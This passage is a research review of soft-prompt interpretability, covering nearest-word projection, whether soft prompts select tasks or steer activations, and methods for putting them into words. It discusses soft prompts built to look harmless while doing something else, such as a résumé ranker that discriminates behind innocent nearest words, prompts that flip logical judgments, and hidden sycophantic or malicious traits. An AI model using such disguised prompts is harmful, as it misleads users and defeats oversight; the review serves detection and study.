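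An ordinary soft prompt is more likely to project onto gibberish. Patel and colleagues trained some on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the words nearest to these prompts had a perplexity of 5.6 to 6.2, against 2.5 to 2.8 for natural text. They also state that replacing the vectors with the projected tokens loses all of the soft prompt's gain. So a trained prompt that projects onto a fluent sentence is unusual, and the most likely explanation is that someone initialized it at that sentence or kept it close to the sentence during training.

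The starting point of training can also affect the nearest words in other ways. Lester and colleagues often initialized prompts with the names of the labels, and found that those names were typically still the nearest words after training. They could not otherwise interpret their prompts. Anyone who saw "positive" and "negative" among the nearest words would guess correctly that the prompt was for sentiment, but whoever set up the training supplied that clue before it began.

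Nobody seems to have repeated the penalty experiment on a model released in 2024 or later, but *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined soft prompts trained in the ordinary way, each with 256 vectors, for six current models. Each vector started as the embedding of a randomly sampled token. Training then made the frozen model imitate a version of itself that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks like mathematics or programming.

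In every model, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their random starting token as the nearest word after training. In five of the six models, the vectors had nevertheless moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34, which corresponds to a turn of 70 degrees or more. The starting token probably remained nearest because unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a vector can move far from one token without approaching another. The nearest token may therefore be far from the vector. In *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026), the vectors that a speech adapter produced for a language model had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to 0.14 with the closest token.

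The sixth prompt, for a version of the 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS model, turned less than three degrees (a cosine of 0.999) but still had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues took solutions to 100 mathematics problems written by the improved version of the model, and compared the improved model's predictions at each position with those of the frozen one. The KL divergence was 0.225 without the soft prompt and 0.030 with it, so the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, compared with 2% for the random starting vectors.

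Those starting vectors were the embeddings of real tokens, so the last figure is close to a direct test of the projection. Most of the nearest words are the same before and after training, and they have almost no effect when used as ordinary words. Cosine similarity ignores length, so part of the soft prompt's effect could come from changes in vector length, and the comparison of predictions covers only one prompt. But the nearest words are still unrelated to mathematics, even though nobody was trying to make them misleading.

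*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports an even more extreme result from a small experiment. It trained prompts of 10 vectors to make a two-billion-weight model add or multiply a list of numbers, with separate prompts for one-digit and two-digit numbers. The four prompts produced exactly the right answer 86% to 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation. The addition and multiplication prompts therefore had identical projections, so no one could have told the two tasks apart by reading them.

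### Evidence in favor of nearest words

The same paper has the best evidence that nearest words can be useful. In its main experiments, researchers trained one to three vectors to help a larger model find objects in pictures, using ten labelled images for each collection. They then replaced every vector with its nearest text token. The model still scored higher than with no soft prompt on six of the eight collections where it could do the task at all.

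The text tokens preserved about a third of the gain on those six collections, and about a quarter over all eight. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* says the replacement keeps most of the improvement, which these figures don't support. In two of the six, the advantage over no soft prompt was less than one point, a difference the paper elsewhere treats as a tie. Replacing the vectors with the nearest patches of real images did worse, with an average score of 5.3, compared with 8.9 for no soft prompt.

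Even the part that survived may have little to do with what the tokens mean. Training began from the embedding of a single space, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point. Inserting almost any token between the picture and the question might shift the score a little. A comparison with random tokens in the same position would have settled this, but the published results don't include one.

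Image patches were more informative when the researchers left the object's name out of the question, so the soft prompt had to supply the missing information. The patches nearest to the prompt's vectors then showed the object itself, while the nearest text tokens remained uninformative. So closeness can sometimes reveal content, if the candidates include the right kind of thing. The replacement scores don't test this case, because they come from prompts trained with the name in the question.

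### Harmful prompts that look harmless

A person who sells or shares a prompt may have a reason to mislead. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that offers a soft prompt for ranking résumés by merit. The prompt discriminates against a minority group, whether or not the company intended it. To reassure customers, the company shows them the words nearest to the prompt, which give an innocent definition of the task. Customers who try the prompt on a few résumés will miss the problem if none of those applicants belongs to the group.

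Their prompts did ordinary classification while projecting onto an unrelated text. A prompt like this one, which they did not train, would have to rank most applicants sensibly and mistreat a few while also projecting onto something harmless. That is harder, but probably not by much, since the misleading text lowered accuracy on SST-2 by half a point and each run took about six minutes, including the evaluation.

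Waywardness can also be a problem for researchers who only want a readable prompt. Khashabi and colleagues point out that when vectors are trained both to do the task well and to project onto fluent text, training can meet both goals with text that has nothing to do with the task. PEZ avoids this because its loss depends on the projected tokens, so the text itself has to work as a prompt. But when Patel and colleagues tried PEZ, it did no better than no prompt, with 38% accuracy against 62% for soft prompts.

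The customers in the résumé example could ask for a test that replaces the vectors with their nearest words, on a model that can follow written instructions. If the rankings change, the vectors were contributing something that the words leave out. That might only be better accuracy, but the customers can't tell from the nearest words.

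## Does a soft prompt instruct the model or push its activations directly?

Nearest-word projection can fail even when a soft prompt has a good translation. Some soft prompts may also have no translation at all, and two accounts of how soft prompts work disagree on this.

On the selection account, the model learned many tasks in its original training, and a prompt selects one by giving evidence about which task the user means. A soft prompt for film reviews would then select a task just as a written question about sentiment does, and a person could in principle write that task down. On the steering account, the trained vectors push the model's activations into states that no text would produce. This raises the model's score, but there may be no sentence with the same effect.

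### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, put the selection account into mathematical form. Suppose a network trains on sequences from many tasks, with no labels for the tasks. To predict the next token well, it has to infer the task from the tokens so far. With enough capacity and training, its predictions approach those of an ideal Bayesian predictor:

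Pr(next token | context) = Σ_τ Pr(next token | context, τ) · Pr(τ | context)

Here τ is a task, and Pr(τ | context) is its probability given the context. A prompt is extra context at the start, so it changes how much weight each task gets but adds no new tasks to the sum.

In their example, each task is a coin with its own bias, and all biases are equally likely in training. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the target coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of six flips with one head gives 2/8 = 0.25, and a prompt of six tails gives 1/8 = 0.125. A prompt of 998 flips with 199 heads gives exactly 0.2, and the real flips that follow barely change the prediction. So a prompt made of ordinary tokens can keep the prediction close to the target, but it has to be long.

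No prompt works if the target is a mixture of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. After eight heads in ten flips, an ideal predictor for this mixture assigns almost all its probability to the 80% coin and predicts heads with probability 0.80. The predictor trained on all biases gives 9/12 = 0.75. Adding a prompt of three heads and three tails makes its prediction worse, at 12/18 = 0.67. A prompt of mostly heads would improve predictions for the 80% coin but worsen them for the 20% coin. No prompt can match the mixture because any sequence of flips turns a uniform belief about the bias into one with a single peak, while the mixture has two.

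Genewein and colleagues show that an ideal predictor has an optimal prompt if the target is a single task that had some weight in training. Prompting can fail for mixtures of tasks and for tasks that require substantially new behavior. They describe exceptions, such as a predictor trained on only two coins, but consider them artificial. They also acknowledge that large language models fall short of the ideal, and that it is hard to say what counts as a new task when nobody knows the full range of tasks in the training data.

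### Soft prompts in trained and untrained networks

A soft prompt isn't evidence in this sense, because its vectors never occurred in training. To see what difference this makes, Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips from random coins. One was a Transformer, the design behind current language models, with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. They froze the weights and looked for the best six-position prompt for the 20% coin, using sequences of 50 flips. They tried all 64 possible hard prompts and trained soft prompts made of six vectors of 128 numbers each. They ran the tuning ten times and tested the results on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips.

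The soft prompt reached the best possible performance in both networks, and no hard prompt did. It produced internal states unlike those that coin flips produce, especially in the Transformer. The predictions still stayed good well beyond the 50 flips used in tuning.

For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts helped but did not reach the optimum in either network, even with 25 vectors, while retraining all the weights did reach it. The theory strictly covers only prompts made of real tokens, but the soft prompts failed on the same target.

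The best evidence for the steering account comes from networks with random weights, which have no skills to select. A soft prompt had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, but it brought an untrained Transformer's predictions close to optimal both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of random bias. The right prediction in these tasks depends on the flips so far, so the prompt had to make the untrained network adapt to its input. The untrained Transformer's performance fell quickly after 50 flips, while the trained networks had no such sharp drop. This suggests a rough way to tell the accounts apart, since a prompt that selects an existing skill should keep working outside the range of its own training data.

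Coins are an unusually favorable case for vectors, since each position allows only two tokens. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found much less steering in an untrained language model. It used prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer, to test for linguistic information in GPT-2. When random weights replaced GPT-2's trained ones, the method barely beat always giving the most common answer. On language tasks, prefixes seem to depend heavily on the model's prior training.

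### What a prefix does inside an attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, explain part of this dependence. In an attention head, position i assigns a score z_ij to each position j, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_r exp(z_ir)

The output at position i is the weighted sum t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector that the head computes from position j.

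Now put one trained vector in front of the input, with score z_is and value v_s. The scores between input positions stay the same, since they depend only on the input and the frozen weights. The only change to A_ij is an extra term, exp(z_is), in the denominator. If a_i is the weight that position i now gives to the prefix, the remaining weights shrink in proportion:

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

t′_i = a_i v_s + (1 − a_i) t_i

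Suppose "tomato" gives a weight of 0.6 to "salad", 0.3 to "fresh" and 0.1 to itself. If the prefix takes half of the total weight, these become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and "salad" still gets twice as much as "fresh". The prefix scales down the original output and adds a bias, which is a multiple of the fixed vector v_s. The input affects only the size of that multiple.

With several prefix vectors, the bias is a mixture of their values. Petrov and colleagues found that the proportions stayed nearly constant across inputs. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) emphasizes that the bias depends on the input, and reports that prefixes, especially longer ones, can significantly change attention patterns in real language models. This is consistent with the derivation, which covers only a single layer whose input hasn't changed. The next layer computes its attention scores from outputs that the prefix has already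 shifted, so its attention pattern can change, though in a more restricted way than if its weights had changed.

Soft prompts have the same limits. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT-style models, a soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix with vectors at every layer. Ordinary text is a special case of a soft prompt, so a written instruction also works by adding a bias in the first attention layer. At this level, instructing a model and pushing its activations are the same thing.

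Petrov's group tested what such a bias can do by training small Transformers on sequences of ten digits and then tuning prefixes for various tasks.

| Original training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Each of these four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, 40 layers | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
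| The same four tasks, 40 layers | Replace each digit with its number of occurrences | 1% |

Retraining all the weights taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, so the task wasn't too hard. The prefix wasn't simply too small, either. In a four-layer model, a 12-vector prefix reached 0% on the counting task, while a weight update with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%.

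Without a prefix, the model in the second row had no information about which of its four tasks to do, and it did each about a quarter of the time. Each prefix selected a task by pushing the model's activations directly into a separate cluster, and the later part of the network then produced the corresponding answer. "Sort ascending" correctly describes what one of these prefixes makes the model do, although the prefix contains no procedure for sorting.

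Petrov and colleagues first wrote that these methods "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns, but the published version says they "may not be able to". The softer wording is safer because the models were so small. The untrained Transformer that learned to follow coin flips may not be a counterexample, since its soft prompt may not have needed a new attention pattern. Predicting a coin mostly requires averaging the flips so far, which a layer with random weights probably does already.

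### What vectors can express that words cannot

A single vector can in principle specify far more behaviors than a single token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign an output token to each input token. A one-token prompt can select at most three of them. Petrov's group constructed a Transformer in which one soft vector can select any of the 27, because the vector stores the full table of answers and the model looks up the relevant entry. They also tested a real model, LLaMA-7B, and got 24,426 different completions by using each of its 32,000 tokens alone as a prompt, and at least 46,812 by varying one vector.

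This comparison gives the text only one position, and a longer text might produce the missing outputs. But Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that extra length doesn't always help. For some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers from text prompts, even if the prompts grow polynomially with the answers. When a prompt is very long, the question makes up a tiny part of the input, and the model's outputs for different questions become alike. There are also fewer possible prompts than answers when the prompt is much shorter than the answer.

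Earlier proofs that soft prompts don't have such limits used specially constructed models. But *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, for a given single-layer Transformer with ordinary fixed weights, there are datasets that no soft prompt can make it memorize.

Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether any text prompt has a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Failing to find a sentence equivalent to a soft prompt therefore doesn't show that none exists.

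### Distance from ordinary text

In early work, Lester and colleagues concluded that soft prompts learn "word-like" representations. When they trained one on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the words nearest to it often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about 20% of the questions were about nature or science. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found instead that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that comparing the two directly may mislead, and that someone could use uninterpretable prompts to manipulate a deployed model.

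The steering account predicts this separation, but the separation is weak evidence for it, because vectors far from any word can still carry ordinary sentences. For example, the speech-adapter vectors in *Are All Models Multimodal?* encode recordings of spoken English, even though they are much farther from any token than a typical token is from its nearest neighbor. Some methods for transferring these vectors to another model placed them about as close to tokens as tokens are to each other, but the transfer still failed.

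A soft prompt can also reproduce the behavior of a known instruction. *Prompts have evil twins* describes training soft prompts on texts a model generated from a written prompt. With more texts, the KL divergence between the model's outputs under the two prompts shrank toward zero. In this case, the written prompt is therefore an accurate description of the soft prompt's effect.

### Soft prompts that reverse logical judgments

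Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, used soft prompts to make three recent language models give wrong answers about syllogisms, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". Some prompts made the models call valid arguments invalid, and others made them call contradictory statements consistent. Extra premises can't make a valid argument invalid or remove a contradiction, so a successful prompt can't work by supplying information about the problem, though it could still act as an instruction about how to answer.

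Chen tested the prompts, which had 8 or 16 vectors, on logical forms that were not in their training data. With new wordings or rephrased questions, the prompts reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted correct answers in Qwen3.6-35B, 53% to 72% in Qwen3-8B, and 40% to 56% in Gemma 4 31B. Each test had at most six targeted forms, so the exact rates are uncertain. But when Chen rotated the forms in the two larger models, the trained vectors beat random ones in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points.

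Chen also searched for readable phrases that would do the same in Qwen3.6. The best ones reversed up to 12.5% of the examples used to choose them, and none of the test examples. The phrases were deliberately neutral (one began "island compass mark. silver ribbon knot."), so other words might still reproduce the effect. A direct command like "Call every argument invalid" would have been a better test, although the task prompt told the models to ignore any text before it, which might have weakened even that.

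Other controls suggest that such a command would describe much of the behavior. Most syllogisms in the dataset are invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would reverse every targeted answer without getting any other item wrong. With no soft prompt, adding a fixed bonus of 2 to Qwen3.6's score for the desired answer reversed 75% of the answers about consistency and 78% of those about validity. The soft prompts still worked when Chen randomized which letter stood for which answer, so they favored the meaning "invalid" rather than a letter. They had little effect when Chen used them on the other task.

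A general preference for one answer doesn't explain everything, however. A constant shift in the scores predicted a soft prompt's effect on individual examples fairly well in Gemma, but in both Qwen models it predicted worse than using the average score. The order of the vectors also mattered more in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B. Shuffling them reduced the average shift toward the wrong answer from 18.3 to 1.3 in Gemma, but only from 19.4 to 16.9 in Qwen3-8B. "Prefer the answer 'invalid'" is therefore a reasonable summary of what these prompts do, but it leaves out differences in how they work across models.

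### Is there an instruction to find?

If the selection account is right about a soft prompt, a description of the task it selects can be faithful without translating each vector. Very different vectors can select the same task, and retraining the "sort ascending" vector from another starting point would presumably produce an example. The selected task may still be narrower than the one the researchers intended, and English may have no short name for it.

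If the steering account is right, text may not be able to reproduce a soft prompt's effect on the model, but it can still describe the resulting behavior accurately. The soft prompt for the 20% coin put the network into a state that no six flips could produce, yet "predict heads with probability 0.2" describes the result almost perfectly. A vector that stores an arbitrary table of answers is much harder to describe, because any accurate description has to list the table.

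Many real soft prompts could fit either account. The mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* makes the model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks where it would otherwise state a result and continue with "Thus". The prompt may act as an instruction to check the work, or it may mainly raise the probability of a few words that happen to lead to better solutions. If it is only an instruction, putting the sentence "Check your work" in the same position should be about as effective.

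## Can a model put a soft prompt into words?

A language model can act on a soft prompt that people can't read, and it can also write English, so researchers have tried to make it describe, or "verbalize", the prompt. Unlike a nearest-word projection, a verbalization can be an ordinary sentence of any length, and it depends on how the model's layers process the vectors.

Ramati and colleagues leave the model unchanged and put the soft prompt in a context that encourages the model to describe it. Kongsomjit and colleagues train a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions.

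### Copying activations into a second prompt

The method of Ramati's group, InSPEcT, is a version of Patchscopes, a general technique for reading a model's activations by copying them into a different prompt. For a soft prompt of n vectors, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the hidden activations at all n positions at one layer, the source layer.
2. Write a second prompt in ordinary text. It lists a few descriptions of other classification tasks and ends with n placeholders, each just the letter x.
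3. Run the model on the second prompt. At a chosen target layer, replace the activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

One listed description is "Determine who is the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe". After reading several of these, a model would normally write another. If it processes the soft prompt as a task, the copied activations should make it describe that task.

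Ramati and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the five classification datasets from the waywardness experiments. They left TREC out of the results because both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor. For each task they trained 12 soft prompts, three at each of four lengths from 7 to 56 vectors, and saved versions of each during training. They interpreted each version with three lists of example tasks and averaged the scores.

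They scored the descriptions with Class Rate and ROUGE-1. Class Rate is the share of the task's label names that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the description shares with a reference description, ignoring common words like "the". They wrote one reference for each task, had ChatGPT paraphrase it, and used whichever of the 8 to 10 versions best matched the description.

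The best descriptions contained every label and had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. One film-review prompt produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", and a news prompt produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?" Other descriptions were less helpful, such as "bad, my dear, this is a great answer" for film reviews with five labels.

Both scores rose with the accuracy of the soft prompt, except for a small drop among the most accurate prompts for Llama 3, probably because of the seven-vector ones. Longer prompts also produced better descriptions. Ramati's group conclude that descriptions become more faithful as performance improves. But both scores measure how well a description matches the task the researchers had in mind, not how well it matches the model's behavior.

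Label words might also explain part of the rise. Training a soft prompt makes words like "positive" and "negative" more probable as outputs, which increases accuracy. The same change could lead the model to write those words after the copied activations. A bare list of labels gets a perfect Class Rate, even though it contains no instruction for choosing between them.

The film reviews with five labels allow a rough comparison between the descriptions and the model's behavior. The soft prompts were only 50% to 60% accurate, and their descriptions often mentioned just "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts had not captured the full range of labels. The model did confuse the extreme labels with neighboring ones, and called 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews "bad". But it called another 43.1% "terrible", a label missing from those descriptions. So the descriptions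 reflected a real weakness but were wrong about which labels the model uses.

### Descriptions that mention shortcuts

A better test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI tend to occur with a particular answer for reasons unrelated to logic. For example, "outside" is associated with entailment, so a model can gain accuracy by reacting to that word.

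Ramati's group trained ten soft prompts of 14 vectors each and saved a version after each of eight passes through the data. This time the second prompt contained no example tasks. It asked, "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", and ended with the placeholders. The researchers counted how often the answers contained the five words that an earlier study associated most strongly with each label. From early in training, these words appeared more often than with untrained soft prompts. Two comparison groups, one taken from the most frequent words in the answers and the other from random words, became slightly rarer.

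They then checked whether the model's predictions showed the same biases. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" are really entailment but the model labels 70% of them that way, its bias is five percentage points. Bias was generally positive where the descriptions contained biased words, and centered on zero where they contained none. A sign test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

This is the most convincing result for InSPEcT, because the descriptions mentioned something that nobody had intended the prompts to learn, and the predictions agreed with them. The p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence, since the data come from successive versions of only ten prompts. Counting words also doesn't show whether a description connected "outside" with entailment or with some other label. Llama might both mention "outside" often and associate it too strongly with entailment, whichever soft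 prompt it has. Ramati and colleagues suggest testing causation in future work by editing a description, mapping it back to a soft prompt, and seeing whether task performance changes.

### Training a translator

To train a translator, Kongsomjit and colleagues needed many soft prompts paired with correct descriptions. Nobody knows exactly what a soft prompt has learned, so they paired each one with a description of the task it was trained for. They built two collections of these pairs.

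One collection contains 5,500 synthetic classification datasets. For each dataset, a larger model, Mistral-Small-3.1, made up five closely related labels, such as star, comet, galaxy, planet and nebula, and wrote 100 sentences for each label. The researchers then trained a 20-vector soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset, with an average accuracy of 73.7%. The target description for each soft prompt was just the list of five labels.

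The other collection has 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing, including summarizing, translating and writing questions. They come from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set of language tasks with written instructions. Here the description to learn was the task's instruction, and the researchers added ten paraphrases of each instruction to get more training data.

They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each collection to write the description from the 20 vectors. They held out a tenth of the classification pairs for testing. The table compares this translator with InSPEcT on those datasets and on the five standard ones, which were not in the translator's training data. Recall is the share of correct labels that appear in the description, and F1 also penalizes wrong words.

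| Dataset | Recall, translator | Recall, InSPEcT | F1, translator | F1, InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic datasets | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| SST-5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.4 |
| AG-News | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Subj | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| SST-2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a dataset with the labels drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, the translator listed all five and added harp, cello and banjo. InSPEcT copied the task about Shakespeare and Marlowe from the examples in its second prompt.

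InSPEcT's results depend heavily on the choice of layers. Kongsomjit's group counted 1,024 pairs of source and target layers in this model and found that most produce nonsense. Trying every pair takes about 25 minutes per dataset on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 95 days for the whole classification collection. They therefore chose one pair using 50 training datasets and applied it to all the test datasets. InSPEcT did much better on the standard datasets, where the group searched separately for each dataset and all the searches together took only two hours. Its complete failure on the synthetic datasets may be partly due to using the same two layers for every prompt.

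A separate search picks the layers whose output best matches the correct description, which someone trying to interpret an unknown soft prompt wouldn't have. With 1,024 attempts, an output may also resemble it by luck.

The translator for general tasks was weaker. Kongsomjit's group compared its descriptions with the real instructions using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The translator averaged 0.238 and InSPEcT averaged 0.143. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the translator scored 0.427 and InSPEcT scored 0.269. In one test task, the model had to decide whether one event could have caused another and answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator named both possible answers correctly but described the task as judging explanations for plot holes.

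It made similar mistakes on seven classification datasets from outside the collection, although it named 78% of the labels on average. For Subj, it correctly named the labels "subjective" and "objective" but described the sentences as Amazon food reviews. For the film reviews with five labels, it described the task as sorting text into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO".

### What the 32% figure means

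A description can resemble the right instruction and still be useless as a prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore gave the descriptions to the original Llama model in place of the soft prompts, on the 96 test tasks. For each task, they generated ten descriptions, kept the one that worked best on the training examples, and tested it on new examples. The ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones averaged 0.70 with the soft prompts and 0.22 with the descriptions. The descriptions therefore kept about 32% of the performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

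On the training tasks, the real instructions scored only about 0.24. If the test tasks are similar, even a perfect description of the task would have kept only about a third of the soft prompt's performance, so the 32% figure doesn't mean that the translator recovered 32% of each instruction. A soft prompt trained on 450 examples probably also leads the model to match the exact form of the answers, and ROUGE-L penalizes extra words around a correct answer.

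Other choices make the figure look better. The percentage is measured from a score of zero, but even a generic prompt with no information about the task gets some answers partly right. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as such a prompt, and 25% did at least as well as the real instruction. Picking the best of ten descriptions also raised the figure; without that selection, the average score was 0.18, about a quarter of the soft prompt's.

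The descriptions worked on GPT-4o mini too, with no loss of performance, so they are usable English instructions rather than strings that work only on Llama. This result doesn't show whether they match the original soft prompts.

### The intended task or the learned one

The translator's training data pair each soft prompt with a description of the task it was meant to learn, even if the prompt makes the model do something else. Suppose one soft prompt makes the model judge a film reviewer's overall opinion, while another makes it judge only the last sentence of the review. If both were trained on the same dataset, they would have the same description in the translator's training data. Writing "judge the last sentence" would then increase the translator's loss, even for the prompt it accurately describes.

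So when the translator can recognize the dataset behind a soft prompt, its training favors the official description of that dataset over a description of what the prompt does. The similarity tests can't detect this error because they also use the official description as the reference. The test that uses descriptions as prompts can't detect it either, because it compares the model's answers with the correct answers to the task, not with the answers the soft prompt produces, including the wrong ones.

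Kongsomjit and colleagues accept that their translator learns "what" the task is but not "how" the prompt solves it. They suggest building new tasks out of smaller ones that the translator already recognizes, such as counting negative words, and training it to list those smaller tasks. That would help if the soft prompts solved the new tasks by way of the smaller ones. If a prompt used a shortcut instead, the list would still be wrong about how the prompt solves the task.

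In some of their own examples, the translator's description matched the soft prompt's behavior poorly. For the labels pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, the translator listed all five correctly, but the soft prompt was only 41% accurate. For gps, lidar, braille, sonar and radar, the soft prompt was 93% accurate, but the translator found only three of the five labels. These cases don't fit what Ramati's group found with InSPEcT, where more accurate soft prompts tended to have better descriptions.

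Kongsomjit's group suggest that a weak prompt may still contain the right instruction, which the model is too small to carry out. That is possible, but the label names may also be easy to recover from any prompt trained to produce them, even if the model often chooses the wrong one. Either way, we can learn little from the list of labels about the 59% of items that the model gets wrong.

The SNLI test avoids much of this problem. Nobody had trained InSPEcT to give the official task description, so nothing in its design discouraged words like "outside". The researchers asked about features instead of the name of the task and compared the answers with the model's predictions. One could test the translator similarly by training soft prompts on data with a known shortcut and checking whether its descriptions mention the shortcut.

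### Reading the prompt or guessing the task

A description can also be correct because the describing model could already produce the answer on its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigated this for activations produced by ordinary text. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its input and output. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a copy of a model to answer questions about activations.

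Earlier studies had evaluated these methods on questions like which currency a country uses, with the country's name in the input text. Li and colleagues gave the describing model the input text and the question, without any activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 64% on six kinds of question, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text alone gave 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method has extracted anything beyond the input text.

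They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This was 82% accurate for currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and the results on most other questions were also comparable. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the words of the input and adding its own knowledge.

Their last control used facts that the describing model couldn't know. They made up people with attributes like a country and a favorite food, and trained the target model, whose activations they wanted to read, on their biographies. When the attributes fitted common associations with the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and the answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned.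 With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on everything.

They also reversed the setup by training only the describing model on the invented people. Its answers about the target model's activations still sometimes matched the invented facts, although the target had not been trained on them. With LIT, 12% to 45% of answers matched, depending on the attribute. Guessing could explain some of these matches, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the rest must come from what the describing model learned in training.

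The failures with invented people are harder to interpret, because the facts the methods missed may have been barely present in the activations. A probe that Li's group trained on activations from a larger set of invented people was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

A soft prompt has no input text for the describing model to reconstruct, but the model can still fill in a familiar task from a few clues. AG-News is widely used, so a model that picks up "business" and "sports" from the vectors may complete the list of labels from memory. The 5,500 synthetic datasets don't have this problem, but the labels in each are closely related. A person who knew only that the topic was musical instruments would probably soon list piano, violin, guitar, flute and drum.

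Guessing can't explain all of the translator's success. Its training covered thousands of topics, and for a held-out dataset only the vectors could indicate the right one. A recall of 0.80 is therefore good evidence that soft prompts carry information about their topic and some of their labels, but weaker evidence that the translator read each label from the vectors. To estimate how many labels could be guessed, one could give a Llama model without the translator's training the topic of each dataset, or two of its labels, and count how many of the others it lists correctly.

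*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* presents an experiment as evidence that soft prompts can be verbalized. A model described images while a soft prompt for finding objects was active, and the researchers had the descriptions summarized as an English prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 out of 100 on average, but a control using the same procedure without any soft prompt scored 12.2, so almost the whole result came from asking the model to describe the images. The soft prompt made a clear difference only on aerial images, where the model was weak and the soft prompt added 4.1 points.

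### When the training data give no clue

Hu and colleagues tested a case in which guessing from the visible data should fail. The number sequences used to train their soft prompts don't mention animals, but 18 of the 20 descriptions named the animal that the original model had been told to love.

Their method, SALVE, puts 128 trained vectors in place of a chat model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and asks the model to repeat that prompt. Researchers had previously used similar questions to get models to define new words added as trained vectors. The model often replies that it is a helpful assistant, or repeats the question, so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 64 candidate texts by adding a sentence to the ones it has kept. It then tests each candidate as a system prompt and keeps the four that make the training data most probable.

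Hu's group also tried a method without a soft prompt. They gave a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, examples of the number sequences and the scores of its earlier proposals. In 20 runs it never named the animal, and one typical proposal described a "strict numeric puzzle solver". Li and colleagues ran a similar text-only control, but here the text alone was not enough. A general preference for one animal can't explain the soft-prompt result either, because the experiment covered cats, dogs, eagles and owls. The soft prompts must have carried information about the animal, though the search also helped select descriptions that contained it.

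In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing dataset. They selected pairs that would make a model flatter its users or act maliciously, although the answers seemed unrelated to these traits. For nearly every model, at least one description clearly reflected the trait. Descriptions of soft prompts trained on randomly selected pairs were almost always generic.

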